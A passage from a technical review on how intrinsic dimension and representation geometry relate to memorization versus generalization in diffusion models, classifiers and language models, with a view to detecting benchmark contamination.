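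They then generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They searched for the training images closest to each one and labelled the likely copies by hand. The model's dimension was generally lower for copies than for other images. Exact copies matched training images whose own estimated dimension was low, which points to data-driven memorization. Partial copies matched training images of ordinary dimension, which points to overfitting. But the ranges for copies and other images overlapped, because images with plain backgrounds had low dimensions even when the model had not memorized them.

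The largest test used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator. Ross and colleagues compared 86 known memorized images with 4,251 others, and the memorized ones tended to have lower estimated dimensions. They calculated dimension from the model's denoising directions. This avoids relying on neighbouring points, a weakness of traditional estimators in high dimensions according to *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026). Some estimates were negative, so only their order is meaningful. No available method could estimate the true dimension at this scale, so the test couldn't separate the two kinds of memorization. An existing measure, based on how strongly the caption changes the denoising direction, gave a clearer signal than dimension, but it requires the caption.

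A high dimension doesn't prove that a model is generalizing either. When Ross and colleagues adjusted prompts to raise the dimension directly, the model sometimes produced chaotic textures with an artificially high dimension. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) instead uses noise shaped by the local geometry of the data to keep a model from collapsing onto its training points.

### Models lose dimensions gradually

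A model can pass through an intermediate stage between normal variation and exact copying. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on subsets of five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces. The estimated dimension was stable at around 10,000 training images, fell smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero with fewer. In several of the collections, models in the middle range produced foggy, washed-out pictures. Models trained on the smallest subsets produced sharp pictures again because they were copying their training images.

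They explain the decline with a toy model in which each data point has 30 numbers, only seven of which vary. Two have a variance of 1 and five have a variance of 0.3. With enough data, a trained network recovered all seven dimensions. With less data, it recovered all seven at first, but lost the two high-variance directions as the noise decreased further, leaving five. The theory predicts that the count eventually reaches zero. Intuitively, a fixed number of examples leaves wider gaps along a direction with more spread, so the model can tell individual examples apart at higher noise levels.

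This order matters for detectors that use only a few directions, since memorization may affect the most prominent ones first. But Achilli and colleagues measured dimension around one central point in image space, not at each training image. Their curves describe how a whole model changes as data become scarce, and don't show that the measure can identify a particular memorized item.

### The manifold comes before the copies

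If a diffusion model with enough capacity fitted its training objective perfectly, it would generate only its training images. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) proposes that imperfect models can do better because a model can learn which images are possible without learning exactly how common each one is, and this needs less data.

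The proof has two parts. First, adding noise soon blurs the training examples enough that they resemble a blurred version of the whole source. Second, the last denoising steps move each point to approximately the nearest point on the manifold, which requires information about the manifold's shape but not about the density of images along it. With *N* examples on a *k*-dimensional manifold, the examples leave gaps of about *N*^(−1/*k*). A roughly trained model comes close to a distribution that covers the manifold down to a scale of about *N*^(−β/4*k*), where β measures the manifold's smoothness.

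For example, suppose *N* is 100 million and *k* and β are both 8. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the examples leave gaps of about 0.1, but the model covers the manifold at a scale of about 0.01, so it fills in regions between the examples. This advantage exists only when β is greater than 4.

The theorem is about a model's accuracy, not its training time. The evidence on timing comes from the same paper's experiments, where the model's distance from the manifold fell early while the rate of copying stayed low, and copying rose later. The proof also assumes that the source has a bounded density, so no single image can have a positive probability. This excludes exact duplicates, the main case of data-driven memorization. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this kind of result as one answer to why trained models generalize.

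### Whether data-driven cases count as memorization

If a prompt asks for a black background, the local dimension will be lower because the background pixels will hardly vary. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, argue that calling this memorization is "conceptually misleading" when the aim is to find unintended copying. They also exclude duplicated images from the data-driven category, because they consider duplication a bias in data collection rather than a property of the images.

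They also object to relying on a single count of dimensions. For example, two sets of four-pixel images could each have two degrees of freedom, and so a dimension of 2. In the first set, all four pixels vary together in two independent ways. In the second, two pixels vary freely and the other two never change. Those two fixed pixels could be a verbatim copy of part of a training image, which the dimension alone would not reveal.

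Kim and Lee therefore measure curvature at each pixel, which is high where the model allows little variation. To isolate the extra rigidity, they subtract the curvature of a less closely fitted baseline, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version of it. Raw curvature, averaged over the image, detected memorized prompts with an AUC of 86.1% in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and subtracting the no-prompt baseline raised this to 99.7%. In v2.1 the AUC rose from 77.5% to 99.5%, but this result covers a narrow range of images because about 85% of the memorized prompts for that generation of the model begin with "Shaw Floors".

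Their definition is closer to what a contamination check needs. In an evaluation, a black background corresponds to a question with such an obvious answer that any competent model gives it, and a duplicated image corresponds to a question that appears on hundreds of websites. Ross and colleagues' scheme puts both in the data-driven category, but only the second is contamination. Subtracting a baseline works like Morris and colleagues' reference model, which removes what general knowledge would supply. The method doesn't capture memorized concepts such as an artist's style, which can affect a whole image without freezing any part of it.

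### Low dimension as a sign of good generalization

A separate line of theory links low dimension to good generalization, but it concerns a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Together, the weights form one point in a very large space, and each training step moves that point. The resulting path, or *trajectory*, is another kind of point cloud. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on training data. Classical theory tries to bound this gap for every possible setting of the weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) explains that such bounds are useless for deep networks because some settings memorize random noise. Researchers therefore consider only the settings that training visits.

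Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, prove that, for enough training examples and with probability at least 1 − γ, the largest gap along the trajectory is at most

2*B* √( (dim + 1) log²(*nL*²) / *n* + log(7*M*/γ) / *n* ).

Here dim is the trajectory's persistent homology dimension, *n* is the number of training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, and *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. *M* limits how strongly the trajectory depends on the particular training examples. If the second term is small, raising the dimension from 3 to 8 multiplies the bound by √(9/4), or 1.5.

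Birdal and colleagues tested the link on image classifiers, using the last 200 to 1,000 weight settings before training converged. For AlexNet, an early image network, they ranked training runs by dimension and by generalization gap, then compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). In another experiment, penalizing high dimension during training improved test accuracy, mostly for networks that otherwise trained badly.

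### Problems with the trajectory measure

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explained much of the correlation between fractal dimension and generalization gap. For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, that rank correlation was 0.67. The ratio of learning rate to batch size had a stronger correlation with the gap, at −0.95. After they removed the effect of the learning rate, the correlation with dimension was no longer statistically significant at five of the six batch sizes. More of the correlation remained in a seven-layer network, and for a version of the measure based on differences in loss.

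In another test, they trained networks to fit random labels, then continued training on the correct labels. Networks trained this way generalize poorly, so the theory predicts a higher dimension. The dimension was higher for AlexNet but lower for two other networks. The dimension also did not track the generalization gap when they changed a network's width.

The bound can still be correct, because *M* may be large enough to make the dimension irrelevant, which Tan and colleagues suggest as one explanation. Leroux and colleagues describe terms like *M* as essentially intractable for the training methods used in practice, though newer bounds replace them with assumptions about how little the trajectory changes when a few training examples change.

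Two of the bound's original authors have since reported a similar failure in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Persistent homology dimension did not track the gap in a small three-layer network, although one version tracked it well in a larger network. The paper proposes *sharpness dimension* instead, which counts directions from the most stretched to the most shrunk until shrinkage would outweigh stretching, then adds a fraction for the next direction. For example, if the logarithmic stretching rates are 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.1, and including the fourth would make the total negative. The dimension is therefore 3 + 0.1/0.5, or 3.2. Among the measures that Tuci and colleagues tested on GPT-2, sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap.

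These measures are of little use to an outside evaluator of a commercial model, because the trajectory is usually private and calculating the sharpness dimension requires both the weights and the training data.

### Why no universal threshold follows

Simple geometry in a diffusion model can be a sign of generalization or memorization, depending on what is measured. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the topological complexity of the weight trajectory correlates very well with the generalization gap in these models, so a simple trajectory would be a good sign. The same model could still have a dimension of zero at a duplicated image, which would be a sign of memorization. That dimension describes the possible outputs around a single item, whereas the trajectory describes a training run.

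A fixed threshold on dimension would fail even if everyone measured the same thing, because the correct dimension varies between items. Suppose a plain image can vary in five ways and a detailed photograph in 500. A model dimension of 5 would be correct for the plain image but a severe collapse for the photograph. The useful quantity is the difference between the model's dimension and the dimension the item should have.

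### What the theory would need for text

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis doesn't apply directly to discrete data such as language. Schulte and Rügamer's argument implies that every sentence is an isolated point of dimension zero, whether or not a model has memorized it. Researchers would have to use a continuous space instead, such as the model's hidden vectors, and those vectors would need to lie close enough to a manifold for a local dimension to make sense. Robinson and colleagues rejected that assumption for a few tokens, including ordinary words such as "Georgia" and "registering", though only in the starting vectors.

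Applying the image theory to hidden vectors would also require a link between those vectors and what the model can write. In the image theory, a low dimension means that the model can produce few variations of an item. A cloud of hidden vectors instead shows how the model represents its input text. A low dimension there might reflect a stored answer, but also simple wording or a rule that the model applies to many questions.

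Finally, researchers would need a substitute for the unknown true dimension. Following Kim and Lee's approach, they could compare the model with an earlier version, or with a similar model that hasn't seen the test. The baseline may not have to be completely free of memorization, since Kim and Lee's comparison of Stable Diffusion v2.1 with v2.0 worked even though v2.0 had already memorized some images. Developers could do the same with saved versions of a language model, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

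Some evidence suggests that at least the order of learning carries over to text. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models for text, which learn to fill in masked characters throughout a passage. Their loss first fell on both training and held-out text, and they began to copy training passages only later. The number of training steps before they began copying grew in proportion to the size of the training set. The study detected copying by matching characters, so it doesn't show whether the dimension of the representations fell at the same time.

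## Experiments in which memorization is induced on purpose

Researchers can study memorization directly by training a network on data that contain no rule to learn. The usual method, which comes from work on image classifiers, is to shuffle the labels, so that pictures of cats may be labelled "lorry" or "apple". Nothing in the pictures predicts these labels, so a network that gets them right on its training images must have memorized them one by one. Researchers can then compare its representations with those of a network trained on correct labels. The theory of image generators predicts that memorization lowers dimension, but experiments with classifiers have found both decreases and increases.

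### Wrong labels and rising dimension

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each once with correct labels and once with 40% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. During training they estimated the local dimension in the second-to-last layer, averaged over 1,280 test images. With correct labels, the dimension fell and then levelled off as test accuracy reached its peak. With wrong labels, it fell less at first, while test accuracy was rising, and then climbed steadily as test accuracy dropped.

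Ma and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the rise in dimension. Early in training, the vector for a cat labelled "dog" lies among the other cats. As the network learns the wrong label, the vector moves towards the dogs, but it is an outlier there because it still carries the features of a cat. Accommodating it takes extra directions in the surrounding space. An average over test images can't confirm this account. Ma and colleagues also used the pattern in a training method that changes its objective when the dimension starts to rise, so that the network does not go on to fit the wrong labels.

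Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) compared 14 networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer, just before the output, on about 2,000 training images pooled from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152, a deep and accurate network, to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94.

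A linear measure would have missed much of this. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network, covering 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer took about 200 linear directions, whereas TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. The number of linear directions also changed across layers in much the same way whether or not the network had been trained.

The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 14 networks, whose depth and design varied along with their accuracy, so it can't show that lowering a network's dimension would make it generalize better. In a separate exploratory run, the last-layer dimension of a VGG-16 network fell and then slowly rose again without substantial overfitting, so a late rise doesn't prove memorization.

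Ansuini and colleagues then shuffled all the MNIST labels and trained a small network until it made no errors on the training images. The dimension of its representations, which had fallen steadily from layer to layer with correct labels, now grew considerably in the second half of the network and nearly reached its maximum, the number of units in the output layer. They concluded that an evaluator could recognize a network trained on inconsistent labels from this rise alone, without a test set. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) cites both studies for the link between low dimension and good generalization.

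### One set of images under two sets of labels

Stephenson and colleagues found a fall where Ansuini and colleagues had found a rise. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and randomly permuted the labels of half the training images. They trained several kinds of network until nearly all the random labels were memorized, and measured manifold capacity, radius and dimension at each layer for four sets of images:

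- *Unpermuted* images had their correct labels during training.
- *Permuted* images had random labels during training, and the analysis groups them by those random labels.
- *Restored* images are the same images as the permuted ones, but the analysis groups them by their true labels.
- *Test* images never appeared in training, and the analysis groups them by their true labels.

When test accuracy was at its peak, VGG-16 had not yet learned the random labels. At every layer, the capacity of the permuted groups was close to 0.04, the minimum for unrelated images. The restored groups looked like the test groups, with capacity rising and radius and dimension falling towards the deeper layers. The network assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true classes, although it was trained on the wrong labels.

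By the end of training, the network had learned to group images by their random labels in its deep layers, so the permuted groups there now had a much higher capacity and a smaller radius and dimension. The capacity of the restored groups had fallen below its earlier level. The early layers had barely changed and still grouped the mislabelled images by what they showed.

The permuted and restored sets contain the same vectors and differ only in their labels. In the deep layers, memorization made those vectors more orderly when grouped by the permuted labels and less orderly when grouped by the restored ones.

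Stephenson and colleagues also tested whether these layers were responsible for the loss of accuracy on new images. They took the fully trained VGG-16 and reset the weights of a single layer to their values at an earlier point in training. Resetting the last convolutional layer (the last one that scans the image for local patterns), while leaving the three layers after it unchanged, gave a network more than 90% as accurate as the best one from before memorization. In AlexNet, resetting the last layer recovered a large part of the lost accuracy, and in ResNet-18 the last two layers had an effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the layers identified from the geometry also changed the networks' behaviour.

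They attribute the delay in memorization to how the effects of many examples add up during training. Each image pushes the weights in some direction. If 250 correctly labelled cats each push one unit in the same direction, because they share features such as whiskers, the total push is 250 units. If 250 unrelated images share a random label, their pushes point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 16 units, the square root of 250. The network therefore first learns the shared features, and the random labels have little effect until later.

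### Why the two results can both be correct

Ansuini and colleagues pooled all the images into one cloud, whereas Stephenson and colleagues made a separate cloud for each label. Suppose a network memorizes random labels by gathering the images for each label into a clump. Before memorization, 50 images with the same random label are as varied as 50 images picked at random from the collection, so gathering them can only make them more compact. In the pooled cloud, however, an image's nearest neighbours may now be pictures of entirely different things that share its label. Those neighbours can differ in many directions, which could raise the TwoNN estimate.

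Shrinking a cluster to a tenth of its width reduces its manifold radius by a factor of ten but doesn't change its TwoNN dimension, which depends only on ratios of neighbour distances. A class's radius can therefore shrink while its dimension stays high.

Another experiment by Stephenson and colleagues supports this explanation, because it uses their measure but groups the images by true label. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths with 10% of the labels randomized. As width increased, accuracy on new images first fell and then rose, a pattern known as *double descent*. The manifold dimension of the test images was higher at the widths where accuracy was worse. High dimension therefore accompanied poor generalization when the images were grouped by true label, as it did for Ansuini and colleagues.

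In experiments with shuffled labels, the direction of the effect depends on what is measured. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) studies the weights rather than the representations. It defines intrinsic dimension as the number of directions in which the weights must be free to move for training to reach 90% of full performance. A simple network needed about 750 directions to learn MNIST with correct labels, but it needed 190,000 to memorize 50,000 shuffled labels, or 3.8 per label.

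*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) measures the dimension of the regions of image space that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, by cutting the space with random planes of various dimensions. The lower a region's dimension, the higher the dimension of the plane needed to hit it. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will often pass through a sheet but will almost always miss another line. Hitting the confident regions took higher-dimensional planes for a network trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels than for one trained on the real labels, so the regions had a lower dimension in the network trained on shuffled labels. This resembles the prediction from image generators.

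In all these experiments, the random labels contradict what the images show, so storing them works against the general rule. By contrast, the answers a model memorizes from a contaminated benchmark are usually correct, so it gives the same output whether it stores them or works them out. Stephenson and colleagues' permuted and restored groups would then be identical, and the contrast that revealed memorization would disappear. Results from shuffled labels therefore probably overstate how clearly memorized test answers would stand out.

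### Memorization across the layers of language models

The finding that memorization is concentrated in the last layers does not carry over well to language models. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer language models on 12 text classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels. To find where a model had stored these labels, they replaced some of its layers with the corresponding layers from a copy trained on correct labels, then checked whether it still gave the wrong answers. In a second method, they reset layers and retrained them on the correctly labelled examples.

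Replacing or retraining any single layer usually made the model forget less than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks the paper describes in detail, fully reversing the memorization required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. In a larger, 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the last ones.

A geometric analysis helps to explain this. At each layer, Dankers and Titov drew a line between the average vector for an example's true class and the average for its assigned class, and tracked the example's position along it. Mislabelled examples started near their true class and drifted towards the assigned one over many layers. Replacing the early layers stopped the drift before it had gone far, but intervening in the last few layers was often too late to stop it.

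Later layers contributed more to memorizing the wrong labels on tasks where the model generalized better, so the image result may be one end of a range. An evaluator checking for contamination therefore can't assume that the last layer is the best place to look, even though many published measurements come from it.

Dankers and Titov also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's vectors as input, to pick out the mislabelled examples. On tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, the probes did poorly even though the models had memorized the wrong labels. A model can therefore memorize a label in a way that a probe can't easily detect.

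### Grokking and overfitting

A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize them, but one trained on an arithmetic task can either memorize the examples or learn the rule. *Less is More* trained a small two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 197. For example, 155 + 88 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 46. The training set contained between 10% and 50% of all possible sums, and the rest were used for validation.

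Networks trained on such tasks sometimes show *grokking*, in which they learn the training examples quickly but start to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Every version of the model soon got almost all its training sums right, but only those trained on more than 20% of the sums reached nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen ones within 60,000 steps. Training accuracy could not distinguish these models from the ones that had only memorized.

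The local dimension of the training data did distinguish them. In all the runs, the average local dimension at the last layer rose over the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, it then fell sharply, starting at about when accuracy on unseen sums began to rise. In the runs with 10% and 15% of the sums, it then stayed mostly flat, and the models never learned to add. The timing of the drop varied considerably between repeated runs, but it coincided with the rise in accuracy each time.

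The drop in local dimension happens at the same time as the rise in accuracy, so it is better described as a way to detect grokking without unseen examples, although *Less is More* presents it as a way to predict grokking. Detection could be useful to an evaluator who suspects that every available test item has leaked. However, the method followed one model through training, and an evaluator of a finished model would have only the last point of the curve. The local dimension was also measured over a mixture of tokens (numbers, the addition sign and the equals sign), so the result does not show which tokens' representations became simpler.

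The paper's overfitting experiment illustrates why a single measurement of local dimension is hard to interpret. The researchers trained BERT to sort lines of dialogue into seven emotions. The average local dimension started at 9.94, fell to about 7.25 after the first pass through the training data, and then rose to about 8 by the end of training. After the first pass, validation loss (a measure of how badly the model's predicted probabilities fit the labels of the validation data) increased strongly, a standard sign of overfitting. But because 8 is still well below 9.94, someone who saw only the first and last values might take the drop as a sign of generalization.

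As the model overfitted, it got better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. A score that weights all emotions equally improved for about three passes and then levelled off, while one that gives common emotions more weight declined from the end of the second pass. The model may have been memorizing the rare examples, as the paper suggests, but it was also gaining some real ability on them.

The dimension rose on the training, validation and test data alike, so it reflected a change in how the model represented this kind of dialogue and did not reveal which lines the model had seen. The same was true of a model that tracks what a customer wants during a conversation. Its validation loss was lowest after 7,500 training steps, which would normally be a reason to stop. However, the dimension was still falling on all three sets, and accuracy on the validation and test sets kept improving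 until about 25,000 steps, when the dimension levelled off. The dimension was a better guide to performance on the task than the loss, but it gave no information about individual items. The paper does find differences between whole datasets after further training, which is a separate use of the measure.

### A language with a known rule

In real text, it is hard to say how well a model could do from general knowledge alone. An invented language avoids this problem because its designers know the rule exactly. Wang and colleagues built one from M, N, P and Q words. The largest network they trained on it lost its smooth pattern between the M and P words during training. In the middle-sized network, the pattern weakened over 500,000 steps but survived. The smallest network kept it, but they followed that network for only 5,000 steps, so this doesn't show that small networks would keep the pattern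 with longer training. They ran each network three times and got broadly the same results, though in the repeated runs the largest network's structure looked weakened and fragmented rather than uniformly erased.

These results describe the shape of the space between words but don't measure its dimension. To measure memorization itself, Wang and colleagues built a second language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence had one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end.

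They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence, with fewer bits meaning that the model gives the sentence a higher probability. A model that knows nothing treats all 60 words as equally likely at each of the six positions, so it needs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but has no knowledge of particular sentences, must still specify one of two positions for the U word and one of ten words in each of six places. It needs

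log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

Perfect general knowledge therefore reduces the average code length of a sentence by 35.44 − 20.93 = 14.51 bits. If the average for the training sentences falls by more than this, the extra reduction must come from knowledge of those particular sentences. This baseline serves the same purpose as Morris and colleagues' reference model, but here the correct reference is known.

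Early in training, the average code lengths of seen and unseen sentences fell together towards the −14.51-bit line in all three networks. In the smallest network, both stayed close to the line for the full million steps. In the middle one, the average for seen sentences fell below the line while the average for unseen ones rose above it, and in the largest network the gap grew much wider. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a seen sentence had a shorter code length than an unseen one. The rate began near 50% in every network, then rose to about 88% in the middle one and approached 100% in the largest.

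Memorization separates seen from unseen sentences well, but it only slightly reduces the number of bits needed to encode the seen ones. The training set contained one million of the two million grammatical sentences, so a model that had memorized exactly which ones were included could encode them with only one fewer bit per sentence on average. Any gap much wider than one bit must therefore come mainly from unseen sentences needing more bits. In this experiment, memorization worsened the model's handling of unseen sentences more than it improved its handling of seen ones.

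### Whether memorization or generalization comes first

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account, in which a model memorizes until it runs out of capacity and only then generalizes. In the invented languages, general knowledge appeared from the start and item-specific knowledge came later. Part of the disagreement may arise because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through training. A model could learn general patterns first in every run and still memorize a larger share of a small dataset than of a large one.

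The other experiments don't support a single order either. Networks with shuffled labels learned the general features first and the random labels later, whereas networks that grokked modular addition memorized the training examples before learning the rule. The order probably depends on how easily training can pick up the rule. Thousands of overlapping examples show which kinds of words follow which, but individual sums give few hints about how modular addition works. If so, an evaluator can't infer from the stage of training alone whether a model's answers come from memory, since that would also depend on the task.

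### Memorized facts in an orderly arrangement

Memorization does not always break up the common structure of representations, so an orderly cloud is not necessarily good evidence of generalization. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers and other sequence models to memorize the links in a large invented network, which resembled a metro map with many lines running outwards from one central station. The station names were arbitrary, so the model could not use a rule to work out which stations were next to each other and had to memorize every link.

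A model could store these links in two ways. In *associative* storage, the stations' vectors are unrelated to each other, and a separate table in the model's weights records which pairs are neighbours. In *geometric* storage, the vectors form a map, with stations on the same line close together. Suppose all the stations on one line have vectors near (1, 0) and all those on another have vectors near (0, 1). The cosine similarity is then about 1 for two stations on the same line and about 0 for two on different lines. Even two stations at opposite ends of a line, which never appeared together in training, have a similarity of about 1.

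To find out which kind of storage the models used, Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave them the last station on a line and asked for the first station out from the centre. A model with only a table of neighbours would have to work back along the line one station at a time, which is very hard to learn without help on the intermediate steps. A model with a map can pick the first station whose vector is most similar to the last station's. They trained models on all the links and on the answers for 75% of the lines. On the remaining lines, the models reached up to 100% accuracy, in networks of up to 50,000 stations.

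To test whether the models had built a map only because they practised finding routes, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models only on links between neighbouring stations. The first and last stations on a line still had more similar vectors than stations on different lines, although no training example linked the first station to the last.

The researchers ruled out other simple explanations. The models could use a table, since small models learned the same links when the researchers fixed the stations' vectors at random values and let training adjust only one later layer. The map was not easier to find, either. On a small network, a table formed in 2 training steps, while the map took about 100. In a simplified model, the researchers traced the map to training's tendency to favour the broadest patterns in the links. It is still unknown why transformers do the same.

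Every link is a stored item, but an evaluator who found these vectors without knowing the training data might take their clear structure as a sign that the model had learned a rule. The model does generalize in one sense, because the map lets it correctly answer questions about routes it never saw. The order in the vectors comes from memorized facts that fit together, and it can't show whether the model has seen a particular fact.

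This evidence comes only from invented networks and concerns similarity between vectors, not intrinsic dimension. But many benchmarks test related facts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. A model that had memorized such a benchmark might also store the answers in an orderly way.

### Direction of change by object measured

The table lists what each experiment measured and how it changed as the network memorized. To apply one of these results to a test, an evaluator would need to use the same measure on the same kind of object.

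| Study | Object measured | Change under memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Local dimension around test images, with 40% wrong labels in training | Falls at first, then rises as the network overfits |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Dimension of images across layers, with all labels shuffled | Rises in the later layers |
| Stephenson and colleagues | Mislabelled images in deep layers, grouped by random label | Radius and dimension fall, capacity rises |
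| Stephenson and colleagues | The same images, grouped by true label | Capacity falls |
| *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* | Directions in which the weights must be free to move | Rises |
| *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* | Regions of image space with confident answers | Dimension falls |
| Dankers and Titov | Position of mislabelled texts between two class averages | Moves gradually towards the wrong class |
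| *Less is More*, addition | Local dimension of tokens from the training sums | Rises, then stays mostly flat; falls if the model generalizes |
| *Less is More*, emotions | Local dimension of tokens from dialogue | Rises from about 7.25 to 8, after an initial fall from 9.94 |
| Wang and colleagues | Predictions from the empty space between word categories | Smooth pattern weakens or breaks up in the larger networks |
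| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Similarity between the vectors of memorized items | Items on the same path become more alike |

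## Observations of language models during training and across kinds of text

Experiments with shuffled labels and invented languages make memorization easy to measure, but they differ greatly from how companies train language models. The developers of some open models have published *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals during ordinary training. Researchers can measure the geometry of each checkpoint and test what the model could do at that point. They can also compare how a finished model represents different texts. In both kinds of study, researchers don't control which texts the model memorizes, so something other than memorization can produce the same patterns.

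### Three phases of pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank (RankMe) through this stage in two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and took the final-layer vector of each text's last token.

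As the models' loss fell steadily, their effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still increasing and OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text unrelated to its context. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the *entropy-seeking* phase. In the *compression-seeking* phase, it fell again as the variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. They found the same sequence in the middle layers and with other collections of text. OLMo-2 7B later went through more expansion and compression, so the same effective rank can occur at several points in one training run.

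They explain these phases without reference to memorized test items, using a toy model that sorts inputs into classes, much as a language model sorts contexts by the token that comes next. The toy model went through all three phases only when some classes were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Otherwise, the compression phase disappeared. The model first separated the common classes and then pushed them further apart, which raised the effective rank. By the time it learned the rare classes, it had no unused dimensions left, so it encoded them along existing directions. The strongest direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

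Language models meet both conditions, because their vocabularies have far more tokens than their vectors have dimensions, and some tokens are much more common than others. We should therefore expect effective rank to fall during pretraining even in a model that was never trained on a benchmark.

### What "memorization" means in these results

Li and colleagues report that memorization peaks near the end of the expansion phase, but they use the word in an unusual sense. They compare the language model with an *infinite-gram* model, which predicts the next word by looking up phrases in the training data. Suppose a text so far ends in "the capital of France is". If that phrase occurs ten times in the training data, and "Paris" comes next in eight of them, the infinite-gram model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8. If the phrase never occurs, the model drops words from the start, one at a time,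 until it finds a match.

For each question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, both models assign a probability to the correct answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The memorization score is the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities:

memorization = ρ( *P*_infinite-gram(answer | question), *P*_model(answer | question) ).

The score is high when the language model assigns high probability to the same answers that are likely based on phrase counts. In all five Pythia models that Li and colleagues tested, the score rose during the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly during compression.

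This is very different from recalling test items. About 89% of the matching phrases were five tokens long or shorter, and only 1.3% were longer than eight. If the training data had contained a whole test question, the match would usually have been much longer. A model can therefore get a high memorization score by learning which short phrases are common, without having seen any of the questions. It could also have stored a few dozen test items word for word with little effect on the score, because the score is a correlation over thousands of items.

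Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied something closer to test-item recall. They followed particular training sequences that Pythia models had memorized, both duplicated and rare ones, and traced changes in the loss on each sequence to different parts of the model. Lower layers were most involved in both memorizing and forgetting, which fits Dankers and Titov's finding that early layers generally mattered more than late ones for memorized labels.

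The evidence for generalization during the compression phase is also open to question. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when the memorization score levelled off, and most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning to use longer stretches of context, such as the whole question. But to say who wrote a novel, a model also needs to have stored that fact. The compression phase may therefore have improved the model's access to stored facts as well as its use of context, and the results can't separate the two effects.

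### Correlation over checkpoints

Across checkpoints, accuracy on the science quiz SciQ correlated negatively with effective rank, from −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B to −0.89 in Pythia 6.9B. But almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, including the number of steps completed. The sign of the correlation also depends on the choice of checkpoints. Accuracy improved during both expansion and compression, so checkpoints from the expansion phase alone would show accuracy rising with effective rank.

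Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Such correlations can show the order of events, and finding the same order in two model families makes it less likely to be a quirk of one training run. But they can't show that compression causes better answers, or that a compressed model has memorized less.

To learn more about causes, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models differed in batch size, learning rate, amount of data and weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. The researchers mainly measured the effective rank of the *unembedding matrix*, the table of weights that converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Larger batches consistently raised this rank and weaker weight decay lowered it, without reliably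 improving or harming performance. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

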